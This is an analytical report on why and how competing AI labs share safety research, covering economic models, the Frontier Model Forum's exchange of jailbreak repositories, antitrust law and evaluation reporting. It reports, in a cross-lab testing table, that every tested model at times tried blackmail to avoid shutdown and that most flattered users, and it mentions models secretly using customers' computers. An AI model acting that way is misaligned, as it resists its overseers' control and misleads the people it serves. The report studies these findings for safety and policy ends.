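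The maker can gain when a rival improves if an accident at the rival would also hurt the maker. Suppose a finding reduces a rival's chance of a serious accident by 2 percentage points, and such an accident would cost the maker 100 through lost customers and new regulation. Each rival that gets the finding then saves the maker 2 on average. Subtracting the competitive loss of 1 leaves a gain of 1 per rival. The maker earns 4 if it shares the finding and 1 if it withholds it, so it shares without any pool or law.

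If a rival's use of the finding saves the maker an amount *a* in expected accident losses, the maker's net loss per rival falls from 1 to 1 − *a*. The maker gains from sharing voluntarily when *a* is above 1. Compulsory publication without a subsidy becomes workable when *a* reaches two thirds.

Labs may still do too little research. When a is 2, a lab will pay up to 9 for a finding: 6 for its own use and 1 for each of its three rivals. The finding is also worth 18 to those rivals, but the lab that produces it collects none of that. No lab would pay for a finding that costs 12, even though the group would gain from it.

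How large a is depends on the type of failure. If a chatbot helps someone make a weapon, people hear about it and may blame the whole industry, whereas a chatbot that often refuses harmless questions mostly sends its users to a competitor. Improvements that rivals send back count in the same way as avoided accidents. If every rival that adopts an interpretability tool sends back a correction worth more than 1, the tool's maker gains.

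### Economic models of sharing security information

Economists studied similar problems in computer security in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to exchange information about attacks. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. A firm that shares information passes some of the benefit of its spending to the other. In the model, neither firm gains or loses when the other suffers a breach, so competition plays no part.

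In the simplest version, one firm's shared spending is a perfect substitute for the other's. Suppose each firm would spend 10 on its own, and an enforceable agreement gives each half the benefit of the other's spending. Each then spends about 6.7 and gets the equivalent of another 3.3 from the other firm, so both are as secure as before at two thirds of the cost.

The agreement doesn't survive if each firm can choose how much to share. When one firm stops sharing, the other has to go back to spending 10. The first still receives half the benefit of that spending, so it needs to spend only 5. Its partner gets nothing back and has no reason to keep sharing. Gordon and colleagues prove more generally that firms that are free to choose end up sharing nothing. This result is stronger than that of the four-lab example, in which a lab that lost nothing to its rivals would not mind sharing. In this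 case a firm withholds even though its partner's success does it no harm, because a partner with less information does more research.

Even enforced sharing doesn't necessarily make the firms more secure. In one of their examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because its savings exceed the cost of the extra risk. For AI, the concern would be that outsiders bear much of the damage, so a pool that saves its members money could leave the public slightly worse protected.

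Their remedy is to charge each firm for the losses the other actually suffers, and to pay each firm a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if both behaved ideally. The payments cancel out when both do, and a firm that withholds research pays for the losses it causes. In the four-lab example, a lab that withheld would owe its rivals the 18 they had missed, which would cut its payoff from 19 to 1. But somebody has to measure those losses, and it would be difficult to work out how much an undisclosed jailbreak harmed a competitor.

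Gal-Or and Ghose reach more hopeful conclusions by taking customers into account. In their model, two firms sell competing products, choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. Sharing risks leaks that would drive customers away, but it also increases demand, because customers trust a firm more if they know that its competitor shares information with it. Under these assumptions sharing and investment reinforce each other, so when one firm does more, the other does too.

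They also find that firms share more when their products are closer substitutes, because in their model sharing softens price competition and firms with similar products gain the most from that. Some of the benefit comes from higher prices, although they calculate that society still gains overall. Firms left to themselves share less than the amount that would maximise their joint profits, which is itself less than the amount that would be best for society.

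The hopeful result depends on demand rising when a competitor shares. If demand falls instead, neither firm shares anything. Sharing also becomes less attractive when security costs grow with sales. For example, if a lab filters every request to its chatbot and gives competitors a cheaper filter, their cost per request falls and they can undercut its prices. A finding that a developer uses once, in training, doesn't lower the cost of each request. People choosing a chatbot probably don't know which companies exchange safety research, though large corporate customers might.

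### Races in which information raises the risk

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that information about how capable each team is can be harmful in a model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and the team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When μ is high, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

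The table uses their formulas for two teams.

| Importance of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When everyone knows both capabilities, the leader sets its safety level according to its lead. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A team that knows neither capability can't lower its safety level because the race is close. But publicity isn't always the worst case. In the last row, where enmity is low and capability matters little, the race is safer when everyone knows both capabilities than when each team knows only its own.

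This argument doesn't apply to sharing a red-team prompt or a method for preventing misuse, which reveals little about who is ahead. A score on the virus questionnaire reveals more, because it shows roughly how much a model knows. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries to build trust, since lower enmity reduces the risk throughout their model. But a discovery that also makes models more capable could narrow the gap between teams, and a narrow lead makes the leader skimp on safety.

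The result also depends on two strong assumptions, that the slightest lead guarantees victory and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) relaxes both. If luck also affects who wins, it is often safer for everyone to know each team's capabilities, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. If the loser's AI can also do harm, the risk rises, partly because each team free-rides on the other's safety precautions.

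More recent work gives another reason to reveal capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research catches up. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is doing so. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, so there is no bargain for secrecy to undermine.

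### What companies publish

The most detailed count of company safety papers is fairly old. Delaney and colleagues classified 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 39% were about better ways of training models on human feedback, 24% about interpretability, 13% about resistance to attacks and unusual inputs, and 11% about safety evaluations. Only one was about deliberately building misaligned models to study them, and none was about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another or about keeping control of a model that its developer doesn't trust.

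The large share for human feedback fits the idea that companies favour research that improves their products, because human feedback also made chatbots more useful. Interpretability fits the idea less well. The count doesn't distinguish between what companies chose to study and what they chose to release. Delaney and colleagues mention several reasons for keeping work private, including commercial disadvantage, national security and not wanting to write a paper. They thought companies would continue to have little incentive to work on deliberately misaligned models, interactions between AI systems, and systems that are safe by design. They suggested that progress on these topics might depend on governments, philanthropists and universities.

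*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts papers on generative AI in general, with 969 from Google DeepMind, 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic, adjusted for authorship. It reports some evidence that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. The fall might mean that Google DeepMind had become more secretive about capabilities while still publishing its safety work, or that it had cut back on both.

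Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before. They also rarely reported results on responsible AI benchmarks, perhaps because they hadn't run the tests or because they reported selectively. Reputational pressure evidently has limits too, since Axios reports that four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) didn't answer its survey. Outsiders still can't tell how many safety findings companies keep to themselves.

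People in the field disagree about why companies withhold safety research. One writer argued online that companies might do so to keep a selling point, or to save the work until customers cared more about safety. Other teams would then waste effort repeating the work, and rivals would build more powerful models without the best available safeguards. The writer thought that most unpublished work probably had more ordinary explanations, such as the time it takes to write a paper and the small size of many results. They also suggested that companies might agree to share sensitive work with one another even when they wouldn't publish it, since private sharing carries less risk of bad press.

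Another writer predicted that labs would share safety research more readily than capabilities research. If ChatGPT can't solve a customer's problem and Claude can, the customer switches. But if ChatGPT blackmails a customer, the customer may give up on AI altogether, and Anthropic will struggle to prove that Claude is safer because such failures are rare. On this view, companies share much of their safety research but invest too little in it, as in the accident example above. A critic replied that much safety research is about getting refusals right, and that customers can easily compare how often two chatbots refuse. The original writer thought this description of safety research was about a year out of date.

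They also debated whether safety against catastrophes could be a selling point. A customer bears only a tiny share of the risk that an AI system will cause a global disaster, and can't avoid it by choosing a different supplier. Even a customer who cared about everyone else would have no special reason to reward a company for keeping its safety research to itself, because the company could reduce the risk further by sharing it with other labs. The reply was that everyday failures and catastrophic ones are often related. A model that secretly uses a customer's computers for its own purposes is a warning of something worse, and also runs up the customer's bill. That gives companies a commercial reason to study such behaviour, but a much weaker one to study dangers that wouldn't harm customers until it was too late.

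## What do competing labs share with each other, and does the law allow it?

Labs acting in their own interest may all withhold findings that they could all use. Several of the largest AI developers have still set up a pool for some kinds of safety information, and two of them have tested each other's models. The pool's members have published little about what they share through it, and some argue that uncertainty about US competition law keeps them from sharing more.

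### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to exchange information about the risks of the most advanced models. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of this information. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

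| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Ways to make a model unsafe, such as poisoned training data or jailbreaks (prompts that get past its safeguards) | The novel-scene prompt |
| Threats | Attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and the people behind them | A group that tries to steal a model's weights |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop weapons | A new model's score on the virus questionnaire |

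The agreement is voluntary, and only member companies receive the information. It is deliberately narrow and meant for risks to national security and public safety, mainly from advanced cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A trick that makes an agent reveal one patient's medical record would presumably fall outside it. The agreement also doesn't list interpretability tools, though members already publish many of them.

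The Forum had already tried something close to coordinated disclosure. When Anthropic published several jailbreaking techniques, and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum arranged for researchers at the other companies to hear about them.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A repository is more useful than a single prompt because a developer can run all of it against each new model before release. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and evaluation datasets on dual-use prompts, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. For example, a nurse or someone planning an attack might ask how a virus spreads.

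The Forum says the exchange has helped its members make their models safer, but it doesn't give the number of findings, the time members took to fix their models, or any before-and-after comparison of the models. A useful figure would be the share of members' models on which a jailbreak still worked a month after it was added to the repository.

Outside tests suggest that members don't protect their models equally well. In FAR.AI's test, Google's model was far easier to break than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, although all three companies belong to the Forum. The attacks used public techniques, so the result is only weak evidence about the value of what members share privately. But a company that hasn't protected its model against published attacks may not make full use of confidential information about attacks either.

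The Forum plans to try exchanging information with companies that aren't members, starting with other developers of advanced models. Newcomers with weaker models, such as xAI, might gain more than existing members but would have less to offer.

The Forum also wants to give the wider field access to tools that are too sensitive to publish. A dataset of dangerous questions would be an obvious candidate, because restricted sharing would let more developers use it while keeping it out of most training data.

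### Sharing information about copied models

Members have also used the Forum to protect their business. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually at much lower cost than building a comparable model from scratch. Companies do this to make smaller versions of their own models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google object when competitors do it to their models without permission. In 2026 the three companies began using the Forum to exchange information about such attempts, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. They want to detect the copying, identify who is responsible and stop it.

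The safety argument for this is that a copied model may have much of the original's ability without its safeguards, and so might help someone create a deadly pathogen. According to an unnamed person cited by Hindustan Times, US officials estimate that copying also costs American labs billions of dollars in annual profit. The three labs have not shown how much of China's progress depends on copying.

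Rivals should find this kind of information unusually easy to share. In the four-lab example, a lab loses something whenever a rival gets its finding. But if OpenAI warns Anthropic about a network of accounts copying models, both gain an advantage over a common competitor, and OpenAI gives up very little. The exchange is so favorable to both that it is poor evidence that labs would share a finding that helps one of them win customers from another. People outside the pool may have mixed feelings about its success, since the copies are often cheap models that anyone can download.

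Even so, people familiar with the exchange told reporters that it remained limited because the companies weren't sure how much they could share under antitrust guidance.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and in August they published separate reports. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, such as filters that block certain requests. The models may therefore have behaved worse in the tests than customers would have seen.

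OpenAI mostly used tests it had built for its own models. Anthropic put the models in simulated situations, such as one in which a model learns that someone is about to replace it. The table gives some results from the two reports.

| What the test looked for | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when the user's conflict with them | OpenAI | Claude did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
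| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Answering factual questions without looking them up | OpenAI | Claude declined up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes |
| Refusing to help with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily than Claude or o3 |
| Telling users what they want to hear | Anthropic | Every model except o3 did this to some degree |
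| Blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down | Anthropic | Every model tried it at least some of the time |

Some of these results reflect badly on the company that did the testing, which makes them more credible. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models, and OpenAI rated Claude above its own models at handling conflicting instructions. A company tends to develop its tests alongside its models, so it can overlook the same problems in both. A competitor's tests are more likely to reveal something the developer had not thought to look for.

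The companies did not claim that their comparison was like-for-like. Each knew its own models much better than the other's, and Anthropic had developed many of its scenarios while working on Claude. A model might do badly in an unfamiliar test because of the tester's setup. Each company also decided what to put in its own report.

A more serious limit is that both companies tested models already on sale. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which neither report evaluated in full. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. Another possible reason is that a tester learns a good deal about a rival's next product. Testing before release lets the developer fix a flaw before any customer encounters it. In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed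 that competing labs test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

### A planned standards body

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that the largest AI companies were working to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its membership and leadership were not yet settled.

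Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They are modelling it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The labs first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

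According to 李's Chinese account of the plan, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would accredit auditors, support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and specify how labs should carry out their voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of that work for the US government, but some members of the group doubted it had enough resources.

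Common rules for reporting incidents could make the pool more useful, because companies would describe similar failures in similar terms. Common tests are a harder problem, because the authority would need to keep at least some test items secret from its founders.

The most contentious question is who has to comply. The planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, though either could come under the rules if their models became capable enough. The authority itself would set the standards and benchmarks for deciding which models are capable enough. According to 李, some people in the industry worry that it could become a barrier to entry for competitors, especially developers of open models.

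A wider group of companies has made looser promises. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security. They agreed to give early warnings of problems and develop common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

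### What US competition law restricts

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. Companies that lose a private antitrust case may have to pay three times the damage they caused.

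Sharing safety research could break competition law because it can also reveal a lab's release plans. Suppose a lab tells its competitors that its next model has failed a weapons test and will be two months late. They can check their own models for the same problem. But they also learn that they have two more months before they face a new product, so they might put off a price cut or delay a release of their own.

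The legal risk therefore depends mainly on what the companies exchange and what they agree to do. The table draws on Felstead and on an October 2026 legal analysis published by Mondaq.

| What the labs do | Main competition concern |
|---|---|
| Share a jailbreak or a defence against it | Usually small, because it reveals little about prices or plans |
| Report the abilities of an unreleased model | Competitors may learn what is coming and when |
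| Test each other's unreleased models | As above, but in more detail |
| Adopt a common standard for releasing models | The standard may keep smaller developers out |
| Agree to pause or slow development | The agreement restricts output, as a cartel does |

The first row has the clearest official support. In April 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which both enforce competition law, issued a policy statement on companies sharing information about cyberattacks. They considered such exchanges unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies designed them properly and kept to technical material, such as signs of an attack and ways to stop it. They did not extend this assurance to exchanges about prices, output, costs or business plans. The statement binds nobody outside the two agencies. A court may find it persuasive, but a state government or a private company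 can still sue.

Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose without violating antitrust law. It also protects companies that follow its rules from some other lawsuits over the information they share. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers relevant AI research, but recommends that Congress make this explicit. The argument seems stronger for findings that resemble ordinary cyberattacks, such as a hidden instruction that makes an agent send out private files. The novel-scene trick is harder to fit under the act, because a user who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a toxin hasn't broken into a computer.

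The act is also unreliable because it is temporary. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress then revived it for short periods. The latest extension that can be confirmed ran to 30 September 2026. Without another renewal, companies would be left with the 2014 statement and the ordinary rules.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. It requires courts to judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. Joint tests of models could plausibly qualify. Agreements that restrict output do not, so the act would not protect a joint pause. Felstead proposes amending the act to allow pauses that companies can link to a specific danger, as long as they are temporary, transparent and open to review.

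### The dispute over an exemption

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked in September 2026 for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could coordinate on safety standards. The case for a waiver rests largely on legal uncertainty, because a cautious company may turn down a lawful project if there is even a small chance of an expensive investigation. Felstead points out that the government used to reduce this uncertainty with general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included "safety zones" for low-risk projects. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them.

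Officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, had opposed withdrawing the guidelines, but he didn't want an exemption either. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, as quoted by Mondaq. He worries that the leading labs would help write rules that newcomers struggle to meet, while gaining permission to coordinate among themselves.

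The Justice Department was more welcoming, though it didn't endorse an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said it was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He also said any lab with a concern would get a meeting, but none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. A company can also ask the department for a business review of a planned project, in which officials explain how they would apply the law to it.

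Legal uncertainty therefore does not seem to be the main obstacle to exchanging technical findings. The Forum's members had been trading jailbreaks under existing law, and by mid-September no lab had asked Woodward to discuss a problem. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Still, updated guidance would take little effort, and it might change what companies share, given the limits on the exchange about model copying.

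Agreements about the pace of development are different, because existing law may forbid them. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go much further than permission to swap prompts. Any lab is free to slow down on its own, but it will be reluctant to if it expects its rivals to carry on.

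Whether a court would accept such an agreement depends partly on whether safety counts as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional body that had stopped its engineers from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument because courts must judge an agreement by its effect on competition, not by whether competition is good for the public. An antitrust expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason agencies arguably can't weigh other benefits against lost competition. If that is right, a joint pause could be illegal even if it made everyone safer. Guidance then couldn't fully solve the problem, and the labs would need either a new law or a government order that applied to all of them.

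A 1969 case about pollution controls for cars shows why officials are wary. The Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers over an arrangement to share their patents on the controls. Sharing would have spread good designs quickly, but the department alleged that the companies had also used the arrangement to delay improvements. It said they had agreed not to install new devices until every company was ready, so that none could gain by being first. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

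A similar arrangement among AI labs could weaken the incentive to make safer models. If every lab must share a new safeguard immediately and can't release a product until the others have caught up, a lab that invests heavily in safety gains little from it. A pool in which labs share findings, but each decides what to build and when to release it, avoids the requirement to wait.

Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey opposed a formal exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another thought the government should regulate the most advanced models directly. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the companies' request "a ruse". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers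 and some smaller technology companies feared a waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

These fears are reasonable even if the labs are sincere. A company outside the pool has to find on its own the flaws that members learn about from one another, and it may also have to meet standards that members wrote. Admitting any developer on the same terms would reduce that disadvantage, but it would also give more people access to working attacks, which is a security reason to limit membership. The pool could compromise by running the attacks on an outside company's model and giving that company the results, as Gray Swan offered to do after its contest.

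In 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies, and senators secured one at an earlier stage of the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The exemption had not become law by the start of December, when lawmakers were still negotiating the bill and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a push to add limits on AI chip exports.

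### Older pools in nuclear power and aviation

Companies in other industries have pooled safety information privately for decades. American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams that include staff from other power companies inspect each plant roughly every two years. INPO then grades the plant and shares the grade with the industry's chief executives, but not with the public. A bad grade embarrasses the company and raises its insurance premiums, because insurers take the grades into account.

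Safety improved greatly over the following decades. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling, reported in 2011 that a typical plant had about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and usually had none by the time of the report. INPO was only partly responsible, since the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and owners had a financial reason to keep their plants running.

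One episode suggests that INPO depended on the regulator. INPO had privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner had not fixed the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe letter, and senior executives left. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, Joseph Rees regards the threat of government action as an important source of INPO's influence.

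Nuclear companies also had less to lose by cooperating than AI labs do. Most served their own regions and did not compete for customers, but an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. In the notation of the previous section, *a* was high and the competitive loss per rival was close to zero.

Airlines do compete for customers, so their data pool is a closer comparison. In 2007, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines began the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme, which combines aircraft data with reports that crews file voluntarily. MITRE, a non-profit, holds the data, removes identifying details and lets an airline compare itself with the whole industry. Airlines can take part without showing their records to competitors. The data does not include fares or plans for new routes.

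It is hard to tell how many accidents ASIAS has prevented. Flying on American airlines had already become much safer in the decade before the programme began, and fatal accidents are so rare that a few years without one are weak evidence that it works. In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had made progress with the programme but still had work to do on predicting and prioritising risks.

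Collecting warnings doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found in existing data that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other around the airport 15,214 times in about three years. The FAA had not moved the helicopter route. An AI lab could likewise receive a repository of jailbreaks and never test its next model against them, and under the Forum's present arrangements the public would have no way of knowing.

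## What is an evaluation result worth to people outside the company?

Most people who depend on an AI model need a conclusion about it, such as whether it leaks private data or how much it would help someone make a weapon. They would have no use for a repository of jailbreaks. A million people can read a published score without making the test behind it much less useful. The problem is that the score usually comes from the company that sells the model.

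### People who act on the results

An evaluation result has decision value when it could change what someone does. A hospital might choose a different model to handle patient records. An insurer might charge more to cover a business whose AI agent is easy to hijack. A developer building a product on another company's model might add its own filters, and a parent might pick a different chatbot for a child. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that thorough reporting helps regulators avoid being too strict or too lax. Good reporting matters especially when a company plans to release a model's weights, because the company often can't undo the release.

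Few people outside the company run their own tests. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out that users and policymakers rely on the results in a model's documentation, partly because doing so takes no computing power. The EU's AI Act also uses benchmarks to identify models that pose systemic risks, so a score can have legal consequences.

A result has no decision value if everyone would act the same way whatever it was. Companies usually publish results in a model card or system card, a document that accompanies a new model. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, automatically graded question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological risk evaluations in Anthropic's model cards, 50% of those in OpenAI's and 80% of those in Google DeepMind's. Models soon get close to full marks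 on such tests, after which a regulator learns little from another high score. Even so, Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stricter precautions, because the results made a serious risk plausible, though they didn't settle the question.

### The value of information

The standard measure of decision value is called the value of information:

value of information = expected utility when choosing after seeing the result − expected utility when choosing without it

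Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person choosing. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a hospital thinks a model is safe with probability 0.9. Using the model is worth 5 if it is safe and −95 if it isn't, because an unsafe model would leak patients' records. Without an evaluation result, the expected utility of using it is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 95 = −5, so the hospital declines and gets 0. With an honest and accurate result, the hospital uses the model if it is safe and declines otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The result is therefore worth 4.5 to the hospital.

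Now suppose companies report a share q of unsafe models as safe. A hospital that acts on the reports will sometimes use an unsafe model, and the value falls to

4.5 − 9.5q

This reaches zero when q is about 0.47, because a favourable report then raises the probability that the model is safe from 90% to just 95%, the minimum at which the hospital should use it. If q is higher, the hospital should ignore the reports. The table also includes a hospital that believes every report, and a small business that would lose only 10 if the model were unsafe.

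| Share of unsafe models reported as safe (q) | Hospital that knows q | Hospital that believes every report | Small business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −3.1 | 0.2 |

The small business would use the model even without a report, so it gains something from any warning, however unreliable the reports are. The hospital needs much better evidence before it will act. A hospital that takes the reports at face value can end up worse off than if nobody had published anything.

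The total benefit of a result is the number of people who see it multiplied by what each of them gains, and each gains more when the result is more credible. If 200 hospitals see an honest result, they gain 900 in total. If 1,000 hospitals see a report with q at 0.4, each gains 0.7, for a total of 700. The company can therefore do more good by making a report believable than by showing it to five times as many hospitals.

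The value of a result also depends on what people already believe about the model. If the hospital were 99% sure the model was safe, it would use the model anyway, and an honest result would be worth only 0.95. Results are most valuable to people who are close to undecided and have a lot to lose.

### Why silence might look like bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, gave a reason to expect companies to disclose results voluntarily. Suppose five companies have safety scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. Each can prove its score or say nothing, but none can lie. If all five say nothing, customers assume that each has the average score, 70. The companies with 90 and 80 are better than that, so they publish. Customers then assume that the silent companies average 60, so the company with 70 publishes too. The last two average 55, so the company with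 60 also publishes. Customers can then work out that the remaining company has a score of 50.

Several of the conditions this argument depends on don't hold in the AI industry. If they did, there would be little need for disclosure laws, because companies would be eager to show good results and couldn't hide bad ones by keeping quiet.

Silence reveals a bad result only if customers know that the company ran the test. Suppose five more companies have never run it, and customers assume these would average 70. The companies with 60 and 50 can now stay silent, because customers can't tell them from the untested ones and will judge all seven at about 66. A company can also run several tests and publish only the one that went well. The published number is true, but outsiders don't know that other results were withheld. Say an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the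 company runs one test and always reports it, q is 0.2 and the result is worth 2.6 to the hospital. If it runs three independent tests and reports any pass, q rises to about 0.49 and the result is worth nothing.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, calls unreported tests "file-drawer" risks. Its questions for developers cover how they deal with selective reporting, whether they tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, and whether they released the same version they tested.

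The choice of test conditions can also mislead readers. McCaslin and colleagues explain that a company that tests a model only with its safeguards on may make it look less dangerous than it would be once someone found a jailbreak. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on the AILuminate benchmark in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when people tried to jailbreak it. A company could truthfully publish either result, but a hospital worried about attackers needs the results from the jailbreak tests.

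Disclosure also has to do the company little harm. In the example, suppose publishing does a company harm equivalent to losing 12 points. The companies with 90 and 80 still publish, but the company with 70 would gain only 10 points by publishing, so it stays silent along with the two below it. For AI companies, the harms include lawsuits, bad press and hints to competitors. Companies also write their reports quickly, on tight release schedules. Developers told Reuel and colleagues in interviews that they give disclosures about social impact a low priority unless these help sell the product or satisfy a rule.

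Finally, the argument assumes that companies can't lie. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and to Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before it came off the market. These cases show that a large company with a reputation to protect may still mislead people about safety, at least while outsiders can't check, though they don't show that AI companies behave the same way.

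### One virology test, two answers

Customers can't rank companies by their scores if each company measures something different. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. When OpenAI released o3, it reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, had both scored 59%. A reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of troubleshooting.

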